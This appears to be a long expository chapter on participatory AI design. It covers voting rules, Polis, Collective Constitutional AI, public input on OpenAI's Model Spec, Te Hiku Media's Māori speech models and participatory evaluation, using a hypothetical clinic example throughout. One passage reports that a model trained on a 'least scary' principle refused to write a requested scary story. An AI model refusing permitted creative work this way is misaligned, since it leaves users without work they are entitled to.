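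Under the Borda count, an option gets points for its place in each ranking. With three options, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0. Lee and colleagues give the example of one voter who ranks *a* above *b* above *c*, and another who ranks *b* above *c* above *a*. Option *b* wins with 3 points, against 2 for *a* and 1 for *c*. But if *c* were removed, *a* and *b* would tie. The Borda count breaks Arrow's second condition because whether *b* beats *a* depends on a third option, *c*.

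All but one of the participants who discussed the matter thought some groups should have more votes than others. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the nonprofit's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Each group's votes were split equally among its members, so each of the three staff members had about 15 votes out of 100 and each of the six donors had fewer than two. Participants said the staff should have the most votes because they ran the service and knew it best. That may be sensible for a small charity, but the same reasoning would give the clinic's managers more votes than its patients.

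The system gave a human dispatcher 12 recommendations, with each stakeholder group's average ranking of them, and the dispatcher made the decision. The researchers tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with the dispatchers'. According to *WeBuildAI*, the half of recipient organisations that received least would have got about 20% of donations instead of 5%. The Gini index, which is 0 when everyone gets the same and 100 when one recipient gets everything, would have fallen from 68 to 42. The median poverty rate in the areas that received food would have risen from 18.3% to 21.6%, and the median distance would have fallen from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

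Choosing recipients at random gave an even lower Gini index of 32, so food could be distributed more equally without participants' models. The models stood out more for sending food to poorer areas. These results come from a simulation that included only some of the constraints the dispatchers had faced, which may partly explain the shorter distances. The researchers had not yet studied the system's effects in the field.

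No models represented the people who ate the food. The researchers explained that these people usually didn't know how the food reached them, and that the nonprofit didn't have their contact details. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. The researchers planned to involve them later, which would matter for deciding what counts as need, because a food pantry's manager may know the neighbourhood's poverty rate but not that half her clients have no oven.

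### Virtual democracy and its errors

In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (2019), Kahng, Lee and colleagues studied the voting step of the same food project. Virtual democracy means learning a model of each person's preferences, using it to predict how that person would rank the options in a new case, and combining the predictions. Noothigattu and colleagues introduced the idea in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), where they applied it to 1.3 million people's judgements about self-driving car dilemmas. The food project's models predicted about 90% of people's pairwise choices correctly. Kahng and colleagues asked which voting rules would usually give the right result despite the errors.

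They assumed that a predicted ranking is less likely the more pairs of options it puts in the wrong order. If *d* is the number of such pairs, the ranking's probability is proportional to φ<sup>*d*</sup>, where φ is between 0 and 1. When φ is 0.5, for example, each additional wrong pair halves the probability.

On this assumption, they proved that the Borda count is robust. If two options' average scores differ enough, the chance that errors will reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. They also proved that a large family of other rules is not robust. These rules follow the majority on every pair whenever the majorities form a consistent ranking, and they can give the wrong result even with many voters and clear majorities.

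Suppose 100 patients rank ten options. Fifty-five put rides first and evening appointments second, while 45 put evening appointments first and rides last. Models are most likely to confuse options that are next to each other in someone's ranking. If a model swaps rides and evening appointments for 11 of the 55, it will wrongly predict that a majority prefers evening appointments, by 56 to 44.

Under the Borda count, first place out of ten earns 9 points and last place earns none. With the true rankings, rides score 55 × 9 = 495 and evenings score 55 × 8 + 45 × 9 = 845. With the errors, rides score 484 and evenings score 856, so evenings win either way.

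But the Borda count is stable here because it overrides the true majority. This may well be fair, as 55 patients get their second choice and 45 avoid their last. Overriding the majority is still an ethical decision about how much to protect people who strongly dislike an option, and statistical robustness alone cannot justify it. Another weakness is that adding an option similar to an existing one can change the winner, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out, so whoever writes the list of options has some control over the result.

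Researchers have since used learned models to vote on behalf of people who miss some votes in a series, as in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025). This is easier to justify than replacing voters altogether, because those who miss a vote can still vote for themselves in later ones.

### Mapping agreement with Polis

Virtual democracy begins with options that someone else has defined, whereas Polis, an online platform for large groups, lets participants supply them. People write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. The software uses a statistical technique called principal components analysis to place people who vote alike near each other on a map, then divides them into opinion groups.

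Organisers can use the groups to look for statements with broad support. One measure, group-aware consensus, is meant to stop a large group from outvoting a small one. It multiplies together the estimated share of each group that agrees with a statement.

Suppose the clinic's 1,000 patients vote on two statements. "Replace the accessible van with a shuttle bus" gets agreement from 90% of the 950 patients who do not use wheelchairs and 10% of the 50 who do. "Open one evening a week" gets agreement from 70% of both. The shuttle has more support overall, 86% to 70%. But if the wheelchair users form one opinion group and everyone else forms the other, the shuttle scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the evening opening scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

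The software forms groups from voting patterns, so it may not put the wheelchair users in a group of their own. If it grouped them with 450 other patients, 82% of the resulting group of 500 would agree with the shuttle. The shuttle's score would then be 0.9 × 0.82 ≈ 0.74, well above the evening's. The measure protects a minority only if its members vote differently from everyone else on enough statements for the software to separate them.

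Most participants vote on only some of the statements, so platforms increasingly predict the missing votes. Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* that models with similar accuracy can differ substantially in how well they preserve the overall pattern of opinion. Organisers who use predicted votes should therefore check both how many individual votes are predicted correctly and whether the predictions change the groups or the top-ranked statements.

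### From public statements to training principles

Anthropic trains its language models partly with a method called Constitutional AI. The developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. During training, a model compares two possible responses to a prompt and chooses the one that better follows a principle, and these choices are used to shape the final model's behaviour. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to have members of the public write the principles:

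1. They recruited 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They excluded people with no familiarity with generative AI.
2. The participants wrote 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start them off.
3. Moderators removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, irrelevant or impossible to understand, which left 275.
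4. The researchers took the statements with the highest group-aware consensus until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723.
5. They merged similar statements and rewrote them as 75 instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's, but the public one put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for disabled people. The two models performed almost equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the difference was comparatively large for disability.

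This is good evidence that public input can change a model's behaviour without making it less useful. It is weaker evidence that the model did what the public wanted, because the researchers had no direct measure of how closely it followed the principles.

The process also avoided the hardest disagreements. The constitution left out both a statement that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights and a statement that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare, because neither had enough support across the two opinion groups. The researchers also did not ask people how to balance conflicting principles, and left this to the model. In the clinic, this would be like adopting both "help people attend" and "help people keep their jobs" and letting the software choose between designs A and C.

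*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as a kind of majority rule. The consensus score is meant to prevent that, but there were only two opinion groups, so it gave no special protection to smaller minorities within them.

### Public input on OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranking four possible responses to each prompt and explaining their choices. A model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in areas such as political content, sexual or graphic content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

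The researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns, wrote changes and tested whether they improved agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the changes, and a model checked them against the participants' explanations. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest.

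Participants could influence the document but not control it, which Delgado and colleagues would call consultation. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. One reason it gave for keeping the final decision was that participants judged single conversations and could not see risks that arise only at scale, such as mass political persuasion. This is a fair reason to reject some of the proposals, but participants could have considered those risks if OpenAI had explained them.

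Companies also combine people's preferences, though less visibly, when they train models on human choices between pairs of responses. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes a result showing that the standard method implicitly applies a voting rule called the Borda count. A company that uses this method has in effect chosen that rule, perhaps without discussing whether it is fair. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes weighting each rater's choices by the rater's chance of being selected for a representative panel, so that a group does not lose influence because the company recruited too few of its members.

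Another approach would let many people contribute parts of an AI system. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that the contributed models could vote on decisions, as in WeBuildAI. But the researchers assembled and ran the test systems themselves, so they have not yet tried shared control.

### A small group with much to lose

Several of these methods would let the clinic replace its accessible van with the shuttle bus, which the 50 patients who use wheelchairs cannot board.

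| Method | What happens to the 50 patients | What would protect them |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | They lose by 950 to 50 | A voting rule that gives minorities a share of the result or a veto |
| Weighting | They lose unless their losses count for enough | Large weights on severe losses |
| Deliberation | They can explain the problem, but others may not listen | Seats on the panel, and a duty to answer their objections |
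| Minimum threshold | The clinic cannot remove the van unless they have another way to get there | A threshold that covers what they need |

Changing the voting rule helps less than the earlier example may suggest. The Borda count protected 45 patients out of 100 in that example, but it does little for 50 out of 1,000. Suppose there is a third option, a mixed service that runs a shuttle and keeps a van on call. The 950 patients rank the shuttle first, the mixed service second and the van last, and the other 50 rank them in the opposite order. The shuttle wins under the Borda count with 1,900 points, while the mixed service gets 1,000 and the van 100.

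Proportional methods do better when the clinic can divide its money. Under the Method of Equal Shares, each voter controls an equal part of a budget, and a project goes ahead if its supporters' shares can cover its cost. If each patient controls $2 a week, the 50 wheelchair users could buy $100 worth of accessible transport a week without persuading anyone else. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) extends this method by letting citizens first vote on how much of the budget to reserve for individual votes, and how much weight to give to different kinds of impact. But giving everyone an equal share doesn't account for conversion factors, so $100 may not be enough.

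A proportional veto lets a group block a share of the options roughly equal to its share of the voters. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) compared how closely voting rules meet this standard. A rule designed to meet it did best, followed by the Borda count, and choosing the option with the most first-place rankings did worst. The veto is useful for choosing among 100 statements, where 5% of voters could block about four, but if the clinic has only three options, the same 5% could block none.

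Giving enough weight to lost appointments would protect the wheelchair users, but the people who set that weight may never have needed an accessible van. Deliberation can correct this, since a patient can explain that she would have to stop treatment without the van. Deliberation may also produce the mixed service, which a vote between two options would miss, but the other patients can listen sympathetically and still prefer the shuttle.

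Minimum thresholds give the strongest protection because no number of small conveniences can outweigh them. They work as constraints, like the minimum levels Nussbaum sets for her list of capabilities. Sen also expects people to agree more easily on basic capabilities, such as health and nutrition, than on a complete ranking of what matters.

However, thresholds can be expensive. If accessible taxis cost $40 a ride and all 50 patients needed one every week, those rides would use the whole $2,000 and nobody else would get one. The clinic might have to limit the guarantee to urgent treatment or ask for more money. A threshold also does nothing for people just above it, such as the warehouse worker who can attend but loses a day's pay.

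The clinic should probably combine the methods. It could first work out the thresholds with the people who depend on them, then drop any design that misses a threshold or is worse than another design under every weighting patients hold. The panel could discuss the remaining designs and vote if it still disagreed. The worst outcome the majority could impose on the wheelchair users would then be much less serious.

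### What a preference leaves out

Two patients may both rank evening appointments first, one because he doesn't want to lose wages and the other because she wants to visit the clinic after dark, when her neighbours won't see her. If the health service can't open in the evening, it can't tell from their rankings what to offer instead. If it knew their reasons, it could ask his employer to give him paid time off and offer her an unmarked car.

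Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, describes a similar problem in AI training. Developers often treat preferences as evidence of values, but a preference may be poorly informed, depend on someone's circumstances or reflect a passing desire. Developers usually can't tell which from the choice alone. Li also notes that the historically disadvantaged US groups in the STELA study discussed different rules for AI than developers had written, partly because of their histories of oppression. A ranking of AI responses might show that difference but not the reasons for it.

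Rankings also leave out how strongly people feel. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives an example in which the Borda count does not select the option with the highest total benefit because nobody ranks it first. Asking people to score each option would capture more, but the scores would still not show why an option is valuable, and people may use the same scale differently.

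Even a written principle can omit the reason behind it. The public constitution included the instruction "Choose the response that is least scary." When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on that constitution refused, while the other model wrote one. The person who proposed the principle may have been worried about threats or manipulation rather than scary stories, but the researchers could not tell from the votes.

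Asking people for reasons can change their preferences. In the food project, one volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, but decided while writing rules that size shouldn't matter. A staff member gave more weight to travel time when she compared pairs, and more to poverty and income when she wrote rules. She chose the model based on her comparisons, because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. If the researchers had used only one method, they would have missed this conflict.

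When participants give reasons for their preferences, others can also challenge those reasons. One patient might oppose evening appointments because she thinks the buses stop too early, and someone else could tell her that the timetable has changed. Another might oppose them because he doesn't want poorer patients in his neighbourhood after dark. A vote would count both objections equally, but a panel that heard the reasons could correct the first and refuse to act on the second.

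Reasons take longer to collect and read, and asking for them can favour people who write or speak well. OpenAI's researchers found that a person reading participants' explanations noticed something the automated process missed, which was that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But they also found that such reading does not scale well. The clinic has only 12 panel members, so it can write a sentence or two of explanation beside each objective, constraint and rule. A developer who later wants to replace the unmarked cars with cheaper painted ones would then know what the patients were trying to protect, and whom to ask.

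## Designing the data, model and service together

The clinic's panel now has a list of objectives, constraints and rules, with a reason beside each. The developers still have to choose which records to train the ranking model on, what counts as a mistake, what patients and dispatchers see, and when a dispatcher can overrule the software. A bad choice on any of these can prevent the system from doing what the list requires. For example, if the training records contain nothing about pay, the model cannot learn who loses wages by attending.

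Co-design means that designers and affected people work out a system's features and rules together. Delgado and colleagues note that it often focuses on a particular product, while participatory design may also cover the organisation around it. The clinic has to design both, because its software is useless without vans, drivers and someone to answer the phone. Critics of participatory projects call it "pseudo-participation" when people only select or judge options that others have prepared. An example would be asking twelve patients to choose between two finished ranking models.

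### Which data to collect, and who controls them

A simple way to involve patients is to go through a printed list of every field the developers want to use with a patient panel. Panel members can strike out a field, add one, or allow a field only for patients who agree to its use. The warehouse worker might want the clinic to know that he loses pay but not who employs him, so the panel could replace "employer" with a yes-or-no question about lost wages. If "employer" is still in the training data a month later, or nobody has asked patients the new question, the panel's decision has not been fully carried out.

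Patients may also care about later uses of their data, which a consent form rarely lets them control. Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, gives its community much more control. According to *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (Te Hiku Media, 2022), the station belongs collectively to five tribes and has broadcast since 1990. At a meeting in 2013, elders and other native speakers passed two resolutions that set its digital direction. They also confirmed that its purpose is to pass on the region's Māori language.

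The station later digitised thousands of hours of recordings, found transcribing them by hand slow, and in 2018 won funding to teach computers the language. When it asked the community for new recordings, it collected 310 hours of speech with matching text within 10 days, as Hickey (2022) reported in the newsletter Numlock News.

Te Hiku Media considers itself the guardian of these recordings, not their owner. Its licence requires anyone using the data to respect the people it came from and to return any benefit to them. The station does not release the data openly, because it thinks most Māori lack the resources to profit from open data while others could exploit it. It decides access requests according to Māori custom. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* adds that contributors keep ownership of what they provide and that the licence forbids using the tools for discrimination or surveillance.

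An organisation can also write such limits into a contract. RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, has published the conditions of an agreement involving Te Hiku Media. The conditions rule out reuse of the material beyond what the parties agreed, and call for a review of whether the tools handle dialect better. The clinic's patients could ask for similar terms, such as a ban on the software vendor using their records to train models for other customers.

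### Which labels and errors matter

A model learns from labels, which are the answers it has to predict. Suppose the developers use "missed the appointment" as the label for needing help, and the panel checks it by calling the patients from 100 past appointments. Twenty patients missed theirs, but five of them had decided to stop treatment. Of the 80 who came, 30 say they gave up something important to do so, such as a day's pay. So 45 patients needed help, and the developers' label would have picked out only 15 of them.

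The panel can examine errors in the same way, by trying out versions of the model on real cases. Suppose version A wrongly refuses a ride to 10 patients, two of whom need dialysis, and version B wrongly refuses 14, all of whom have check-ups that could wait a week. Version A is more accurate, but the panel could reasonably prefer B. The exercise changes nothing if the developers still choose versions by overall accuracy.

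*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes how Te Hiku Media faced this choice with its speech recognition model. Over several versions, the model's word error rate on Māori fell from 27% to 10%, while its training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000. Three or four data scientists and engineers study the error rate of each new version, two or three language and data specialists read its transcripts, and then everyone meets to decide what to do.

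One version tended to drop text when a second person started speaking. The specialists made a 60-minute test from the station's radio news, in which a presenter introduces clips from interviews. The team then joined recordings of different speakers to create more training examples. The next version had a lower error rate, but the specialists found it had lost part of the local dialect.

Native speakers in the region often pronounce "wh" as "h", so "whakarongo" (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo", although the spelling keeps the "wh". Earlier versions of the model handled this, but the new one sometimes turned "whakamua" (forward) into "haka mua", which makes no sense. The team held the model back because this error misrepresented the people it was for. The model also confused "ko" with "kua", but the team would have released it despite that error, because either word could be grammatical.

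The team suspected that 930 hours of added English recordings had taught the model to write every "h" sound as "h". The team then added about 90 hours of Māori with more regional variation and over 500 hours of synthetic speech that switches between languages. The model's handling of dialect improved enough for release, and its overall error rate fell again.

This is unusually good evidence of participants' influence, because people who knew the language stopped a model that scored better. However, those specialists were staff, and the organisation itself wrote the account, so it does not show how much influence an ordinary speaker has. The team also added both kinds of data at once, and its explanation of the fault is still a guess.

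### What the interface shows

Paper prototypes, rough drawings of each screen or message, let people criticise an interface before anyone has spent much on it. A clinic patient could read a draft that says "You do not have a ride this week" and point out that it gives no reason and no number to call. If the final message has friendlier wording but still no number, the developers have used her comments only to polish their own design.

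*Towards Designing for Resilience* (Romero Lauro, Gautam and Kotturi, 2026) describes an interface that made a task easier for most people but removed something one of them wanted. The researchers worked with Prototype PGH, a feminist makerspace and small business centre in Pittsburgh, to introduce BizChat, an AI tool that drafts business plans. Many of its features came from four earlier workshops with entrepreneurs at another local centre. Some of the entrepreneurs typed slowly or struggled with files and passwords, and few had time for a course on AI. BizChat therefore accepts speech, takes information from a business's website, explains each part of a plan as it comes up, and suggests questions for a human adviser.

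Between January and August 2025, 21 people used BizChat at four workshops, and nine more found it by word of mouth. The researchers let people use the tool without taking part in the study, and 18 of the 48 people on the platform chose that option. This is a good test of whether consent is real, because they could refuse and still use the tool.

The researchers interviewed eight workshop participants and two people who support entrepreneurs. A jewellery and clothing designer said her last plan had taken six months, but BizChat gave her a draft in minutes. A friend then helped with the financial projections, and the plan helped her get into a major fashion event. Two founders of a training workshop for neurodivergent people liked seeing their ideas in the language funders expect. In the terms of the capability approach, BizChat helped people get past funders' expectations, which are a social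 conversion factor, and sometimes difficulty with typing, which is a personal one.

People who used BizChat made on average fewer than one direct edit to the finished draft of their plan. One adviser worried that the tool might invent details that sounded too convincing for anyone to challenge. A freelance designer had come to think through his plans, but his website supplied so much information that BizChat skipped its questions and wrote the whole plan at once, and he felt less ownership of the result. Romero Lauro and colleagues suggest letting users choose between a quick draft and one that makes them stop and think.

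The researchers did not formally assess the plans' quality, so the evidence that BizChat helped comes mainly from what people said. They also advertised the sessions as business planning workshops and played down the AI to avoid putting off people who were anxious about it. One participant, who avoids AI for political, environmental and creative reasons, objected that this made AI seem normal and took away people's chance to refuse it. The researchers now recommend being open about the AI from the start.

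### When a human takes over

The clinic's dispatcher will sometimes know something that isn't in the model's data, such as that a patient's lift is broken. Role play can show whether the dispatcher could act on it. One patient plays the dispatcher and another calls to say that the car has no ramp. A developer plays the software and may read out only what the screen would show. Within ten minutes they might find that the dispatcher can see a patient's rank but not the reason for it, or needs a manager's approval to change the rank. If the finished system has an override button but the dispatcher is told off for using it, the service still hasn't addressed the patients' concern.

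Human control came up repeatedly in ARTIS, an Italian project to build an AI reading aid for children who have difficulty understanding texts. In *A Participatory Strategy for AI Ethics in Education and Rehabilitation*, Cesaroni, Pasqua and colleagues (2025) explicitly base the project's design on the capability approach. They argue that the usual AI ethics checklists are designed around independent adults, whereas children, especially disabled children, depend on others. The project team therefore also asks which capabilities the tool promotes or restricts, whether it suits a child's stage of development, and how children can keep some control of their own learning.

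ARTIS has three phases: building a first version, refining it with the people concerned, and testing it in real settings. In the second phase, the researchers held two focus groups and a series of interviews with six developers and six clinicians from a treatment centre in Rome. The developers considered data quality and whether the vocabulary and pictograms were suitable, while the clinicians considered whether the tool would help with rehabilitation and what people would expect of it.

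The clinicians spent much of their time discussing how far to automate the tool. If the software does too much, the adult can no longer guide the session. If it needs constant attention, the adult ends up managing the software instead of helping the child. Developers and clinicians also turned out to have different ideas of how the interface should work, so the team built a second prototype to reconcile those ideas.

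ARTIS is meant to involve teachers, families and children, among others, but the sessions that Cesaroni and colleagues report included none of these three groups. That is a serious gap in a project about children's capabilities. A therapist can tell when a child no longer follows a story, but may not know that the child finds the pictograms babyish and hides the screen from friends. The team could let children try two versions with different amounts of adult help and watch when they ask for more help. Cesaroni and colleagues also do not specify which features changed in the second prototype, so readers cannot trace a clinician's comment to a change in the tool.

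### Why participation thins out at model building

Mushkani's atlas found participation at the problem formulation stage in nearly ten times as many projects as at model development. One reason is that a panel meeting monthly cannot keep up with developers who make several choices a day. Te Hiku Media avoided this problem by employing language specialists, but a small clinic may not be able to afford that.

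Another reason is that developers describe these choices in technical terms, even when the choices affect who benefits. Few patients could say how strongly a model should penalise large weights, but they could say what they think of the result if the developers ran two versions on last month's requests and showed them the 12 patients who would get a ride under only one version. The developers should bring any choice that changes the list this much to the panel before settling it, because patients who first hear about the model when it is finished can only accept or reject it.

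Participants can also influence a model without designing it. Te Hiku Media's language specialists changed a model's behaviour through the training data, the tests and the decision to delay release. Contributing in these ways is probably a better use of people's time than learning how neural networks work.

Some projects do not build a model. BizChat's users could influence its questions and buttons, but it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, which existed before the workshops began.

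### When the model comes before the community

A developer trains a foundation model on a very large body of data, and others then adapt it to many tasks. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) argue that a "participatory ceiling" limits how far affected communities can shape such a model directly.

Developers most often collect outside input by paying raters to choose the better of two responses. Some also ask members of the public to propose rules for the model's behaviour, as in Collective Constitutional AI, or ask outside experts to try to make the model fail. None of these methods normally lets participants decide whether to build the model, what data to train it on or where to deploy it.

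Suresh and colleagues give two reasons for the ceiling. Companies have little incentive to share control, because they answer to shareholders and often bear no legal liability for how others use their models. Participation also depends on people's knowledge of a particular setting, and a general-purpose model is not built for one. A teacher can say a great deal about an AI tutor in her own classroom, but much less about whether "being respectful" matters more than "conveying clear intentions" for a model used everywhere. Publishing the model's code and weights would not remove the ceiling, because a central organisation would still have to build the model, and few can afford to.

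Their proposal is to move most participation to two layers above the foundation:

- The **foundation** is the base model. Its developer should respond to demands from the layers above, for example by paying writers whose work it uses.
- The **subfloor** serves a whole field, such as health care or journalism. It can include shared datasets, adapted models, audits and complaint procedures. Non-profits, unions or local governments would own it.
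- The **surface** is a particular tool in a particular place. The people there help to design it, and can decide not to use a foundation model at all.

In one of their imagined cases, software transcribes conversations between doctors and patients. Patients' organisations pool recordings of different accents and dialects, use them to improve a shared model, and check it for known dangers, such as those facing Black women in maternity care. Each hospital and its patients then decide whether they want the software. In another case, a journalists' union negotiates payment for training data, because individual writers have too little power to do so.

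The layers would partly solve the problem of the vendor that sells one clinic's ranking model to 40 others. The clinics could share common work, such as testing vehicle descriptions with wheelchair users, and their patients could still set their own priorities. But Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that a subfloor that covered too much, such as the whole English language, would be as remote from people as the base model. They also warn that powerful organisations could use a subfloor to look participatory, and that maintaining one takes time from people who may have little to spare.

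### The layers in practice

Their three case studies are hypothetical, but real projects provide a partial test. BizChat had a surface but no subfloor. The researchers first tried openly available models on a private server, but could not keep up with new versions or afford to run them as fast as commercial ones. They then relied on a company's models, although some entrepreneurs worried about who would see their business ideas. Romero Lauro and colleagues now call for shared computing resources that would protect participants' data, which would provide part of a subfloor. Switching between models has become easier, but each provider still sets its own rules on keeping data.

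BizChat also shows that people can control the user-facing part of a service without owning the software. Two participants wanted to run workshops in their own communities, one of them because "if I did it, they'd believe it". The researchers did not observe whether the workshops took place.

In Montréal, community organisations had more influence on the model itself. Mushkani and 30 organisations reduced 634 ideas about public space to six criteria, and collected 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images. They used these to adjust Stable Diffusion XL, a general-purpose image generator. When residents compared the adjusted model's pictures with the original's, they preferred the adjusted model in 700 judgements and the original in 300, and had no preference in the other 1,100, just over half of the total. Community input therefore improved the model on balance. Mushkani treats the neutral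 answers as a reason for further discussion rather than more training, which might force a preference that people do not have.

Papa Reo, Te Hiku Media's language platform, looks most like a working subfloor. According to the Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*, it is meant to let smaller Indigenous communities build their own speech tools while keeping control of their data. Unlike in the proposal, Te Hiku Media trains speech models itself, so it depends less on a company's base model. The Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022) reports that the station bought its own computer for training at half price.

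This independence is expensive. The government granted Te Hiku Media $13 million over seven years from 2020, according to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform*. Few communities have that much money or three decades of recordings, so Papa Reo's value as a model for others depends on how much of its work they can reuse.

Even a strong subfloor may give a community little control over the foundation model. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023), who worked on Māori speech technology, responded with *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*. Te Hiku Media's licence can protect its own archive but can't stop companies from training on Māori speech they find elsewhere. The ceiling on participation remained in 2025, when OpenAI asked about 1,000 people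 how its models should behave but kept the final decision.

These cases support the claim that people have more influence over a model's use in one field or place than over the base model. They give less support to the hope that work in the upper layers can lead to changes in the foundation, because none of them clearly had that effect. It is also unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong. Suppose the clinic uses a general-purpose model to answer the phone, and the model sends a car without a ramp to the woman who uses a wheelchair. The clinic, the group that adapted the model and the company that trained it could each blame the others.

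The clinic cannot redesign the base model, but it can negotiate its contract with the vendor. The contract could require notice before the vendor changes the model, forbid training on patients' calls, and let the clinic leave without losing its records. The panel could also write a set of test calls, including one from a patient who needs a ramp, and have the clinic rerun them whenever the model changes. If the new version fails a test call, the clinic should go back to the old version or have a person answer the phone.

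## Evaluating the system with the people it affects

Suppose the clinic has used its ranking model for six months, and missed appointments have fallen as the developers hoped. The patients' panel also wanted people to be able to attend without losing wages or being noticed, and attendance figures don't measure either. If the health service calls the system a success based on those figures alone, it will be back to judging the system by the goal it had before patients took part.

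In a participatory evaluation, affected people help choose the criteria, interpret the results and decide what follows. The clinic could do this in five steps:

1. **Agree on the questions.** Before the launch, the panel and the health service write down what they want to find out, such as whether more patients can see a doctor without losing pay.
2. **Choose measures.** For each question, they pick a survey item, a record or an interview that could answer it.
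3. **Take a baseline.** The service collects the answers before the first ride, because six months later few patients will remember exactly what they could do before.
4. **Interpret the results together.** Patients see the figures before the service publishes them, and help explain any that surprise the evaluators.
5. **Decide what follows.** The panel and the service keep, change, pause or end the system, using whatever authority they agreed on at the start.

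*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) recommends turning people's concerns into clearly defined things to measure before choosing any metric. Evaluators often skip this step and use whatever numbers they already have. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a rail company that wants software to rank job applicants. One concern is who consistently benefits from the system and who takes on new risks. The evaluators define what fairness means in that workplace, list observable signs of it, and work out which signs they can get from the software's outputs and which they can see only by watching people use it. At the clinic, testing the model's outputs could not show whether a patient lost a day's pay.

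The other three sample concerns are about the rail company's staff, for example whether the tool creates extra work for them. Job applicants would probably have started with different concerns.

### Supplying data or sharing control

A patient who rates her ride out of five supplies data, but she shares control of the evaluation if she also helped choose the question and has a say in how the service responds to a low score. Mushkani uses this distinction to argue that AI projects should document how people's involvement shaped decisions, as well as who was involved.

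In 1998 the evaluation researchers Cousins and Whitmore proposed three dimensions for comparing evaluations: who controls the technical decisions, which groups take part and how deeply they take part. If all 1,000 patients affected by a system fill in a form that the software vendor wrote, the evaluation includes almost everyone but gives them no control and very little to do. If twelve of them instead write the questions, analyse the answers and draft the recommendations, those twelve have much more influence, but the other 988 have none.

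Cousins and Whitmore also distinguish two purposes of participatory evaluation. Practical participatory evaluation aims to produce findings that people will use, so it mainly involves those who can change a programme, such as its managers and staff. Transformative participatory evaluation aims to reduce injustice, and usually includes the people the programme is supposed to benefit. The clinic could therefore run a practical participatory evaluation with its dispatchers and nurses without speaking to any patients.

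Sharing control can be difficult even when everyone intends to. *Unpacking the Participatory Process* (Weaver and Cousins, 2004) describes an evaluation at a hospital in Ottawa that was about to shrink its 45-bed palliative care unit. Managers wanted to know how the unit's roughly 60 volunteers should work afterwards. They formed a committee of three volunteers, a nurse, three managers and the evaluator, Weaver. The members decided together what information they needed, edited the questionnaires and interpreted the findings, but Weaver alone analysed the numbers and prepared the presentation.

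One volunteer complained that she felt like a rubber stamp for decisions "already made". The evaluator and a senior manager had been settling technical questions quickly, without explaining enough or considering other members' ideas. Weaver reports that the group overcame the friction once it recognised the problem. The nurse, however, persuaded the committee to add a survey of nurses, arguing that they worked so closely with the volunteers that the evaluation would be incomplete without them. Nobody invited patients or their relatives to join the committee.

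Cousins and Whitmore's idea of control covers how to carry out an evaluation but not whether or when to start one, as AcaWiki's *Framing participatory evaluation* explains. This gap matters for AI projects. The clinic's panel could write every question and still find that the health service had renewed the vendor's contract before the evaluation began. To prevent this, the service could put the evaluation date in the contract.

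### Measuring what people could have done

The clinic can count attendance at the front desk. Finding out who could have attended is harder, because an unused opportunity leaves no record. The evaluators have to ask patients whether they could have come, and patients may be wrong. For example, a woman who has never asked her employer for a morning off may not know that he would agree.

Al-Janabi (2017) reports in *Do capability and functioning differ* that some researchers doubt that capabilities can be measured directly, partly for this reason. Asking about each opportunity separately would also fail to show that the parent with two small children has to choose between her appointment and their care.

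One solution is to ask people why they do or don't do something. In *The Development of Capability Indicators*, Anand, Hunter and colleagues (2009) turned Nussbaum's list into more than 60 survey questions, most new and some from an existing British household survey. 1,048 people in the UK answered them online in February 2005. One question was whether they ate fresh meat, chicken or fish at least twice a week. Among people who answered "no", the researchers counted those who couldn't afford it as lacking the capability to be adequately nourished, and vegetarians as having it.

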